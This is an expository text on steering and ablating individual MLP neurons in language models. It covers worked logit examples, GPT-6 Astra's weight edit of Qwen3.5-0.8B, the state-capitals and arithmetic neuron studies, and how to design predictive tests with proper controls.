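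s·a·(w·U_t)/ρ.

Take an invented model whose residual stream has only three numbers, and suppose it is answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The two leading answers are "Austin" and "Texas". For one neuron, g·x = 3 and u·x = −1.4. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation a is about −4. Let

w = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.2),

U_Austin = (1, 2, −1),

U_Texas = (1, 2, 2),

with ρ = 1. Then w·U_Austin = −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.5, and w·U_Texas = −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.1. At its normal activation, the neuron contributes (−4)(−0.5) = 2 to the logit of "Austin" and (−4)(0.1) = −0.4 to the logit of "Texas". Suppose the rest of the model gives "Austin" a logit of 10 and "Texas" a logit of 11.

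| Factor | Activation | Contribution to "Austin" | Contribution to "Texas" | Final logits | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 and 11.0 | "Texas", by 2.7 times |
| 1 | −4 | +2.0 | −0.4 | 12.0 and 10.6 | "Austin", by 4.1 times |
| 2 | −8 | +4.0 | −0.8 | 14.0 and 10.2 | "Austin", by 45 times |

Switching the neuron off and doubling it each shift the logit difference by 2.4, in opposite directions, but only switching it off changes the top answer. A researcher who overlooked the minus sign and clamped the activation at +4 would get logits of 8.0 for "Austin" and 11.4 for "Texas", making "Texas" 30 times as probable.

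The calculation covers only the neuron's direct contribution, not the later layers' response to the change. It also treats ρ as fixed, although altering the neuron changes the size of r, which slightly rescales every logit. A neuron in the last layer has no layers after it, so the hand calculation captures nearly all of its effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, a neuron in layer 23 has eight layers after it.

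### Temporary changes and permanent edits

An altered activation lasts only while the researcher's code is intervening. The alternative is to edit the stored weights. For scaling, the two are interchangeable, because

(s·a)·w = a·(s·w).

Multiplying a neuron's activation by s at every token has the same effect as multiplying its stored output vector w by s once. Zero ablation at every token is equivalent to replacing w with zeros. Mean ablation also requires a constant vector that the layer adds to every token, and some models have no place to store one. Resampling has no equivalent in the weights because the replacement value changes from run to run.

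A temporary change can be limited to one token position or to some users' requests, and it is easy to compare the model with and without it. A weight edit applies to every token that the edited copy processes, and undoing it requires a record of the original weights. However, the edited model runs at normal speed on ordinary software. Editing weights can also alter one part of an output vector and leave the rest alone, which scaling can't do.

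### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B

An edit of this kind attracted wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. When Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons at length, it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this happened in 93% of its answers, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

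Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the steps from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version of it that loops. It ran the model on all eight and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The average for the looping texts minus the average for the productive ones, scaled to length 1, gave a direction v, by the usual recipe for a steering vector. Finally, it changed the output vectors of some neurons in layers 15 and 19:

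w → w − α(v·w)v.

The quantity v·w is the part of w that points towards looping. Setting α = 1 removes that part, and larger values reverse it. If v·w is 0.3 and α is 6, the new value is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5. At an activation of 2, the neuron used to add 0.6 in the looping direction and now adds −3. Everything else it contributes stays the same.

Astra found the strength by trial and error on practice problems. The unedited model solved about 9% of them. Editing every neuron in both layers raised this to 33% with α = 1 and to 48% with α = 3. The same kind of edit along a random direction gave only 12.5%, which is good evidence that the direction mattered. The final version used α = 6 and edited only the 64 neurons in each layer that contributed most to v on looping text. With this edit, the model solved 55%. Each output vector in this model has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024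 = 131,072 weights.

On the final tests, only 33% of the MATH-500 answers still ran out of space. Scores rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The improvement in instruction-following fits the idea that the edit stops loops wherever they occur.

Takehi and colleagues presented the result as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. A group at the University of California, San Diego disagreed. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering. The reason is visible in the formula. If the edited neurons in a layer have activations a₁, a₂, … and original output vectors w₁, w₂, …, the edit changes what that layer adds to the residual stream by

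−α[a₁(v·w₁) + a₂(v·w₂) + …]·v.

The direction is always v, and only the strength, in square brackets, varies from token to token. The strength is a weighted sum of the current activations. Adding this vector while the model runs, without changing the model's weights, would give the same result. Wang and colleagues then trained the weights in the sum, which improved the edit further.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that readers of the original post would wrongly assume that Astra fixed Qwen by looking only at its raw weights. Astra did work only from raw numbers in some of the other experiments, which used small networks, but for Qwen it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems or texts. The objection is about how Astra found the edit, and the edit still improved Qwen. It also makes the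 edit easier to understand, since the edit turns out to be a familiar steering method stored in the weights.

The problem with negative activations applies here too. Astra chose neurons that pushed towards looping on looping text, so on that text the sum in brackets is positive and the edit pushes away from looping. On text where the same neurons have activations of the opposite sign, the sum is negative and the edit pushes towards looping.

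Barry dealt with this by treating the choice of neurons as an optimisation problem. The edit had to push looping tokens away from v by at least a set amount and move productive tokens by at most a small amount in either direction. Solving each version of the problem took about a minute, compared with roughly eight hours for Astra's search. With Astra's direction and only eight neurons per layer, the new edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. The new edit used sixteen neurons in total and Astra's used 128, so Astra's success doesn't show that all 128 were necessary.

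The source of the direction also matters, but the evidence differs on how much. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real output. In Barry's test, a direction from the model's own output scored 47.8%, only about four points lower. Barry reselected the neurons for each direction, which may have made up for some of the difference.

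Adding a fixed vector can also work. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to find and train between 140 and 139,750 weights in the same model. The training concentrated on a few internal values that hardly change from token to token. Multiplying a nearly constant value by a changed weight gives a nearly constant result, so the edit acted like a fixed vector added to the residual stream. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% against 6.7% for Astra's, but it did somewhat worse than Astra's with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's reached 62.2%, so the two seem to help in partly different ways.

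The edit removed an obstacle, as Takehi and colleagues say, and the higher score isn't evidence that Qwen learned new mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with its long reasoning mode off, the default setting. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

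The size of the gain was also hard to predict. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra made only one attempt at each number of test runs, and that more runs didn't always help. With 25 runs, it scored just 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on instruction following, where it had scored 49.0% with 10 runs. Others have reproduced the effect of the finished edit, scoring 50.9% and 52.1% on MATH-500, so the edit is reliable, though the search that found it may be less so.

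### The state-capitals case

The Astra edit involved one direction and one kind of failure. The state-capitals study by Arora and colleagues was more ambitious and tried to alter separate steps in a chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote 50 questions like the one about Dallas for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model. Answering correctly takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had found learned features for these steps in a different model in 2025, so Arora and colleagues already had a list of groups to look for.

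The researchers used RelP to find the 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They sorted 23 of these into six groups, which matched Lindsey and colleagues' list. Thirteen of the 23 contribute through negative activations, so the problem described above affects over half of them.

To test a group, the researchers multiplied its activations by a single factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's most likely next tokens. For example, they expected suppressing the "say a capital" group to stop the model from naming capital cities. The other expectations in the table follow from the names of the groups.

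| Group | Neurons | Expected effect of suppressing it | Did the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | An answer that doesn't fit Dallas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | The capital of another state | Yes, as expected |
| State | 6 | No clear route from the city to its state | No |
| Capital | 6 | Something other than a capital | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Something other than a capital | Yes |
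| Say Austin | 3 | An answer other than "Austin" | Yes |

Arora and colleagues report that the changes matched each group's supposed role. The "Texas" result is the most persuasive because it matches a specific prediction about content and required altering only two neurons.

Steering the "state" group may have failed because the model doesn't need the word "state" to get from Dallas to Texas, or because neurons outside the group carry the same information. The result still serves as a rough control. The group has six neurons, as many as "capital", and steering it left the top answer unchanged, so altering six neurons doesn't automatically produce a new answer.

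Arora and colleagues then tested one neuron on all 50 questions. They chose L23/N8079-, which had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group and whose automatic description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. They scaled it by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probability of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most questions, steering this neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The hand calculation shows that if "Texas" is a close second, a neuron that adds two logits to "Austin" can decide the answer without storing any fact about Texas. That may be why changing one neuron was enough here, although making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many.

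This is better evidence than the test of the six groups, because the researchers used the same nine factors for every question and 49 of the questions were not used to find the neuron. But "a majority" could still mean many failures, and all 50 questions have the same form. The result supports a claim about how this model answers such questions, but it may not extend to other ways of asking for a capital.

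Hand-picking the neurons is probably the less serious of the two weaknesses in the test of the groups. Choosing neurons by their descriptions makes the groups look tidier than the full set of 257, but it can't by itself make the model name another state's capital. It does leave the contribution of the other 234 neurons unknown.

Choosing a separate factor for each group is a bigger problem. If altering an irrelevant group had a 20% chance of changing the top answer at any given factor, then trying nine factors with independent effects would produce at least one change with probability 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. Similar factors tend to have similar effects, so the true probability would be lower, but a change at some factor is still much weaker evidence than a change at a factor named in advance. Negative factors also test something different from switching a group off. A factor of −4 would take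 the neuron in the hand calculation from an activation of −4 to +16, and its contribution to "Austin" from +2 to −8. An answer that changes under this reversal may survive ordinary ablation. The output also need not change in proportion to the factor, so a result at −4 is weak evidence about the result at 0.

In a stricter version of the study, the researchers would settle these choices before altering the model. They would select and group the neurons by a written rule, perhaps using an automatic system such as ADAG, and apply the same factors, say 0 and 2, to every group on all 50 questions. They would write down what kind of answer they expected from altering each group, on how many questions they expected it, and which answers should stay the same. For example, with the "say a capital" group switched off, the model should still answer "Texas" when asked which state Dallas is in. As a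 matched random control, they would apply the same factors to the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

Replacing activations would allow an even more precise test. The researchers could identify the neurons for Texas and for California, then give both groups the activations they have when the question is about Oakland. If the groups are labeled correctly, the model should answer the Dallas question with "Sacramento". Only that answer would fit the prediction, whereas any of the 49 other state capitals would fit it if "Texas" were just suppressed.

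## Predicting the effect in advance and testing the prediction

A correct prediction is stronger evidence when it was unlikely to come true by luck. If a researcher has mislabelled a group of neurons and predicts that switching it off will lower some token's probability, the prediction will still come true about half the time. One success therefore favours the right label over a wrong one by 2 to 1 at most. Predicting that the model will answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas question is much riskier. If the model gives that answer in 80% of trials when the label is right and 2% when it is wrong, one success favours the right label by 40 to 1. Ten correct predictions of whether a probability will rise or fall could also favour the right label by up to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, to 1 if they were independent, but predictions for ten questions built from one template are not independent.

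### Setting up a fair test

Researchers have to make the prediction before they see the result, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. In the hypothetical email case, the researcher might write down the following before switching off the exclamation-mark group. The figures are invented.

| Test | Prediction | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | "!" becomes less likely at the end of sentences in emails | No fall in more than 5 of 100 emails |
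| Content | A full stop takes its place | Anything else in more than 10 of 100 emails |
| Size | The probability of "!" falls by 0.3 to 0.5 on average | An average outside that range |
| Scope | "5!" in mathematics and "!=" in code stay the same | A different answer in more than 2 of 100 cases |

Without the last column, the researcher could count a fall of 0.01 as a success. Scope is the hardest row to fill in. A sample of ordinary text on unrelated subjects, with an upper limit on the KL divergence, covers some of the inputs the researcher hasn't thought of.

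The test also needs new prompts. One set is for finding the neurons, another is for choosing the scaling factor, and a third is kept for the final test. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, split their data this way for models that take both pictures and text, and no picture appeared in more than one set. This is stricter than splitting the data only by question, because two questions about the same picture have a lot in common.

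For the matched random control, several random groups are better than one. If the selected group has no special role, the chance of it doing this well is roughly

p = (1 + number of random groups with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random groups).

The p-value can be as low as 0.01 with 99 random groups, but no lower than 0.25 with three. Even with three, a very large gap between the selected group and the random ones is convincing.

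Random groups of neurons can be too weak a control. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested to zero on every token. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Most randomly chosen neurons therefore contribute little on any given token, so a selected group may outperform a random one just because its neurons are active. A stricter control uses neurons that are equally active on the same prompts, or groups that the researcher selected for some other behaviour.

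Researchers also need to know how often striking results occur when no theory predicted them. The website *Neuron Persona Library* shows how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. The pushes were large, 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it say it was a smallpox virus. Finding a single neuron that turns the model into a character is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that character, since about one push in 26 produces some character.

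Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the only difference was the other prompts in the batch. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in all three batch arrangements tested. Repeating a few runs with and without the alteration shows how much of a change is due to chance.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether an explanation of a model's internals predicts its behaviour better than reading the prompt does, which is a useful baseline. Anyone who reads a cheerful email and is told that its exclamation marks will disappear can guess that full stops will replace them. Knowing about the neurons improves on this baseline only when it lets the researcher correctly predict something such a reader would get wrong, perhaps that the factorial sign in "5!" will survive.

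Finally, the write-up should give every count, including the failures, because someone who plans to use the alteration needs to know how often it fails.

### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

A prediction about one neuron depends on two kinds of knowledge. Let m be the quantity of interest, such as the logit of "Austin", and let G(x) be its gradient with respect to the residual stream at the point where the neuron adds its output. For a modest change, scaling the neuron by s changes m by about

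Δm ≈ (s − 1) · a(x) · (w·G(x)).

In the hand-worked example, the activation was −4 and each unit of activation changed the logit of "Austin" by −0.5. Switching the neuron off therefore changes the logit by (−1)(−4)(−0.5) = −2, the same drop found before. A description of the text that activates a neuron helps to predict a(x), but it may be no help in predicting w·G(x), which determines which tokens' logits rise and fall.

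The "John" neuron, L28 n2760, shows how much a prediction based on a neuron's output can differ from one based on the passages that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that it makes "John" more likely both when the model is asked about the fourth Gospel and in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Based on this output, switching the neuron off should make "John" less likely in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the activating passages might conclude that the neuron mixes scripture with computer security and that the effects of switching it off will be arbitrary.

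To find out what a neuron adds, researchers translate its output vector into words with a tool called a lens. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that people can partly interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. The simplest lens multiplies w by each token's stored vector U_t, as in the hand calculation, and ignores the later layers.

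Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which makes an allowance for those layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to pick out concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream for a small change in one number of an earlier layer's residual stream. The researcher computes this table at many token positions and takes the average, J. The score of token t for a neuron is then

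score(t) = U_t·(Jw).

If the neuron works through negative activations, −w replaces w.

For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, with w = (1, 0) and U_John = (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so the neuron seems to have nothing to do with "John". But if the later layers usually turn an increase of 1 in the first number into an increase of 0.8 in the second, the J-lens gives "John" a score of 0.8.

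Averaging also weakens the method because some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight them, mostly by discarding clusters with poor readouts. It brought out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the J-lens did. But both versions apply one fixed table to every prompt, although the later layers respond differently to different prompts. A readout is therefore a good basis for predicting the direction and content of an effect, but the size of the effect on a given prompt still depends on the activation and on how close the competing tokens are.

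Such a prediction would miss half of what a neuron does if the neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for predictions about content, because removing a neuron's contribution should rarely take away an unrelated concept along with the intended one. However, the figure is for individual activations, so the same neuron may still have different effects in different contexts, especially if its activation changes sign.

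They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If an output means "John" in both layer 20 and layer 28, a researcher can compare neurons from different layers and group them by their outputs. This is useful in practice because single facts are usually spread over many neurons. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, using the passages that activate each neuron, its automatic description and its J-lens readout.

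A report by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) also suggests that a learned feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the most thorough attempt to predict what neurons do from written descriptions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each, which a judge model then used to make predictions.

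The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a given passage, compared with random text. It could also estimate the activation on each token, at least where activations were strong. Using the descriptions, a model could write new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The last result is the most impressive prediction of the three because the text didn't exist beforehand.

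The 95% figure overstates how well the judge would do in everyday use, because random text makes an easy comparison. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" separates passages about Denver from random passages about cookery or tax law, but separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. The judge's picks are also less reliable when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron is active and when it isn't. The judge finds 95 of the 100, but it also wrongly picks 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its picks are correct.

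The token-by-token test comes closer to measuring an effect. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which raised the loss, and then substituted the judge's estimated activations. The estimates undid 73% of the increase that could be undone. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.08 of that, the estimates would undo about 0.058.

But the judge only had to supply a(x). The model supplied w and all the later layers, so the neuron's contribution had the right effect whether or not the description mentioned that effect. A description of L28 n2760 that listed every activating passage but left out "John" could score perfectly on this test, but it would be nearly useless for predicting which word disappears when a researcher switches the neuron off. The 73% is good evidence that descriptions capture when a neuron matters and how active it is. To test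 predictions about alterations, the judge would also have to predict which tokens will become more or less likely, and by how much.

The descriptions work best for extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are also easier to describe. The effect of switching a neuron off is therefore easiest to predict where the neuron is strongly active. If a researcher instead clamps the neuron to a high value on unrelated text, the description doesn't cover that text or how later layers respond.

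### The dispute over readable neurons

Whether such predictions can work for most neurons depends partly on how many neurons have one clear job. The most optimistic figures are in an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing at positive values and another at negative values can count as two poles with one main job each.

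Cammarata notes that the 90% figure changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one job. One neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, but its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool can also count too many jobs. It sometimes gave the Titanic neuron an unrelated second job because it processed only the earlier words, not the "boat" that came next. In smaller samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons' strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures.

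The essay explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who knows this history could predict that switching the neuron off will affect both the abbreviation and the phrase, while the combination might seem random to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

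Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image model with the famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article, reports a new interpretation, that the neuron responds to a V shape both share. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata found that 99–100% were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the model's size and training data the same.

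The case for superposition begins with the observation that models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. "Dog" is 0.5 on neuron A and 0 on neuron B, while "apple" is 1 on A and 0.5 on B, so switching off A would disturb both concepts, though they are unrelated. The article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a tiny network 400 features to represent and only 30 neurons, which forced features to share neurons. Such experiments show what a network does when sharing is unavoidable, but they are weaker evidence about large language models, where related concepts can share a neuron without being packed at random.

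According to the news article about Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The function of each neuron can be clear while the computation that thousands of them carry out together remains obscure.

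The reply with the most data comes from inneratom-ai, who tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many neurons each model must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure in Goodfire's paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left one always-on expert out of its count. With that expert included, Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

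This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one function. It matters for steering because a larger model uses more neurons on each token, and these could add to or offset an alteration's effect. Preserving nearly all of a model's predictions is also a stricter requirement than controlling a single behaviour, which sometimes takes only a few neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Another is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. If this is right, a neuron could have one clear function and still be hard to turn up safely,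 because its output vector would overlap slightly with directions that represent other concepts, and doubling the activation would double the interference.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. So far, the evidence that neurons are readable is best for strong activations in the few open models researchers have examined. testingthewaters asks for tests on stranger inputs, such as gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. These inputs would also be good tests of alterations, because they are the least likely to be on a researcher's list of normal inputs.

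### Naming the wrong answer in arithmetic

Addition allows very precise predictions about a model's output. If a researcher has correctly identified the neurons that make an answer end in 7, altering them should change the model's answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of prediction in Llama 3 8B, using additions with numbers and answers below 1,000.

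They started with activation patching on each neuron in layers 16 to 31 and kept the 320 with the largest average effect on the answer. Setting all 320 to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%. When 320 random neurons were set to zero instead, accuracy averaged 92.1% over three attempts. With a gap this large, three attempts are enough to show that the selected neurons matter, but not what each one does.

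To sort the neurons by digit, Du and colleagues first tried an earlier study's method, which looks at the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly, but this categorized only 66 of the 320 neurons. They then trained a simple linear classifier on 8,000 sums to predict a digit of the answer from all 320 activations. It was right more than 90% of the time on the 2,000 sums used for evaluation, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit.

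To change a final 6 into a 7, the researchers set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activations on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, the answer ended in the chosen digit 81.4% of the time. An alteration that only made the final digit wrong at random would produce the chosen digit about 11% of the time. For the tens digit, the success rate was 68.1%.

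The success rate varies with the distance between the two final digits, a pattern visible only because Du and colleagues published the results for all 90 pairs. Changing 8 to 7 worked 99.9% of the time, but changing 9 to 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. Changes between neighbouring digits, counting 9 and 0 as neighbours, averaged about 96%, while changes between digits five apart averaged about 62%. Du and colleagues suggest a link to earlier evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, on which final digits go round in a circle. A researcher could now use the distance between two digits to predict the success rate for each pair in another model. Using the 81% average as the forecast for every pair would be badly wrong for many of them.

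Changing 0 to 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, and the failures were mostly special sums, such as those with two equal numbers or an answer that is a multiple of 100. Changing 0 to 4 worked in only 29.9% of cases, and those failures followed no single pattern.

The test is strong on what the alteration changes but less complete on how far its effects extend. Switching off the neurons for one digit had only a mild effect on sums with other final digits, as expected from the neurons' labels. But a pattern that specifies only the last digit leaves the other digits open, so both 137 and 147 would fit it. Other tasks may also be affected. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a single mechanism in layer 18 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B that helps to work out both 7 + 9 and the day two days after Friday. Anyone who alters arithmetic neurons should therefore write down beforehand the expected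 effect on questions about weekdays and months.

### Predictions for new models, pictures and languages

Repeating the procedure in many models can show whether a prediction is general. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the same contrast to pick out language-selective units in 18 models. Ablating those units severely impaired performance on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not, so the direction of the effect held well beyond one model. The random control is open to the objection about activity, though, because a random sample will contain very few of the always-active outliers that such a contrast tends to select. A fairer control would have ablated neurons with equally large activations but no preference for language.

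Wang, Hu and Jiang tested transfer to new material within a model, using two picture-and-text models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and four tasks: answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, writing a caption and matching pictures to text. They first replaced the output of each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention block, with the average of the other heads' outputs to see which heads mattered for the task. They then ranked neurons by how much disturbing the important heads reduced each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer.

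This ranking uses both sides of a neuron, multiplying its activation by how well its output vector matches the answer. Masking the selected neurons on unaltered pictures reduced task performance more than masking the neurons chosen by earlier methods. For steering, the researchers learned a separate scaling factor for each selected neuron, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. Performance improved on all four tasks in both models. The direction of the effect was predictable, but the factors were learned from examples, so the method didn't require predicting the size of the improvement.

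Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, set a harder test with models that take recorded speech. The model was given an utterance and had to classify it as angry, fearful, happy, sad or neutral. The researchers looked for emotion neurons in eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu, and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for the test.

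They scored neurons by activity alone. If P(e) is the share of tokens on which a neuron's gate value is positive during speech with emotion e, the score is P for the neuron's favourite emotion minus P for the runner-up. They selected the top 0.5% and either set them to zero or multiplied their activations by 1.5. As a measure of selectivity, they used

selectivity(e) = change in accuracy on e from altering its own neurons − average change on e from altering the other emotions' neurons.

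If switching off the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry speech by 15 points, and switching off the neurons for other emotions lowers it by 5 on average, selectivity is −10. The other emotions' neurons act as a stricter control than random neurons would, because the researchers selected them in the same way as the anger neurons and they also respond to emotional speech.

Neurons that came from a single language had little in common with those from another. Usually, less than 10% of the neurons in either language's set were in both. More recordings from one language didn't help beyond about 50 per emotion, but combining languages did. The best method averaged each neuron's scores across the eight languages and subtracted 0.3 times their standard deviation, a small penalty for inconsistency. These are its average selectivity results, in percentage points:

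| Model | Switched off, original languages | Switched off, new languages | Turned up, original languages | Turned up, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −9.9 | −9.9 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | −16.8 | −19.3 | +7.3 | +6.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −7.3 | −9.5 | +6.0 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | −6.7 | −7.9 | +3.4 | +3.6 |

The effects went in the predicted direction in every column and were about as large in the four new languages as in the eight original ones, so the original results would have given a good forecast for the new languages. Notably, scores based only on activity could achieve this. The task was to recognise an emotion, and a neuron that responds to anger has an obvious connection to the answer "anger". The connection between input and output is much less obvious for the "John" neuron.

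The predictions got worse when Zhao and colleagues required stricter agreement across languages, ranking each neuron by its lowest score in any language. Switching off the neurons selected this way in Qwen2.5-Omni moved selectivity slightly in the wrong direction. Across emotions, the effects were largest and most stable for anger, happiness and sadness. They were weaker for fear, which some models could hardly recognise even before the alteration, so there was little accuracy to lose.

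The models may already have encountered the four new languages in training. Each language was also represented by only one collection of recordings, and some collections used actors while others used natural speech. When Zhao and colleagues compared the patterns of activity, recording style explained the similarities at least as well as the relationship between the languages did. A forecast based on recordings of actors speaking French might therefore hold for acted German but fail for a spontaneous French phone call.

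## How strength and combination change the effect

Doubling the change to a neuron's activation doesn't always double the effect, and altering two neurons together doesn't always produce the sum of their separate effects. A researcher can measure each neuron once, then scale and add the results to estimate the effects of other alterations. These estimates are fairly accurate for small changes to single neurons, but they can be badly wrong for the larger changes to whole groups that steering usually requires.

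### The straight-line estimate

The calculation is the same as in attribution patching. If g is the gradient of the quantity of interest m, changing a neuron's activation by Δa has an estimated effect of

Δm ≈ g·Δa.

For a group, the estimate is the sum g₁Δa₁ + g₂Δa₂ + …, with one term for each neuron.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested over what range the effect stays linear. They asked seven models, from the older BERT to Llama 2 70B, factual questions such as which city is the capital of Japan. They then shifted a single MLP neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to 10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right answer. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts from −2 to 2. In six of the models, 92% to 97% of randomly chosen neurons were linear, while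 in Qwen2.5 7B, 65% were. The fit was worse over wider ranges of shifts.

Random neurons are an easy test of linearity, because most of them barely affect the answer and very small effects tend to look linear. But Zhao and colleagues also tested the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each question, in four of the models, and found that 88% to 96% of those were linear too.

A high correlation shows that the points lie on a line, but this is less useful if the researcher can't work out the slope beforehand. The gradient should give the slope, but in these experiments its size was right and its sign was often wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with the measured slope was only 0.007. The proposed fix, NeurGrad, multiplies the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation, which raised the correlation to 0.73. Integrated gradients reached 0.51 and took about 120 times as long as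 NeurGrad on Llama 2 7B.

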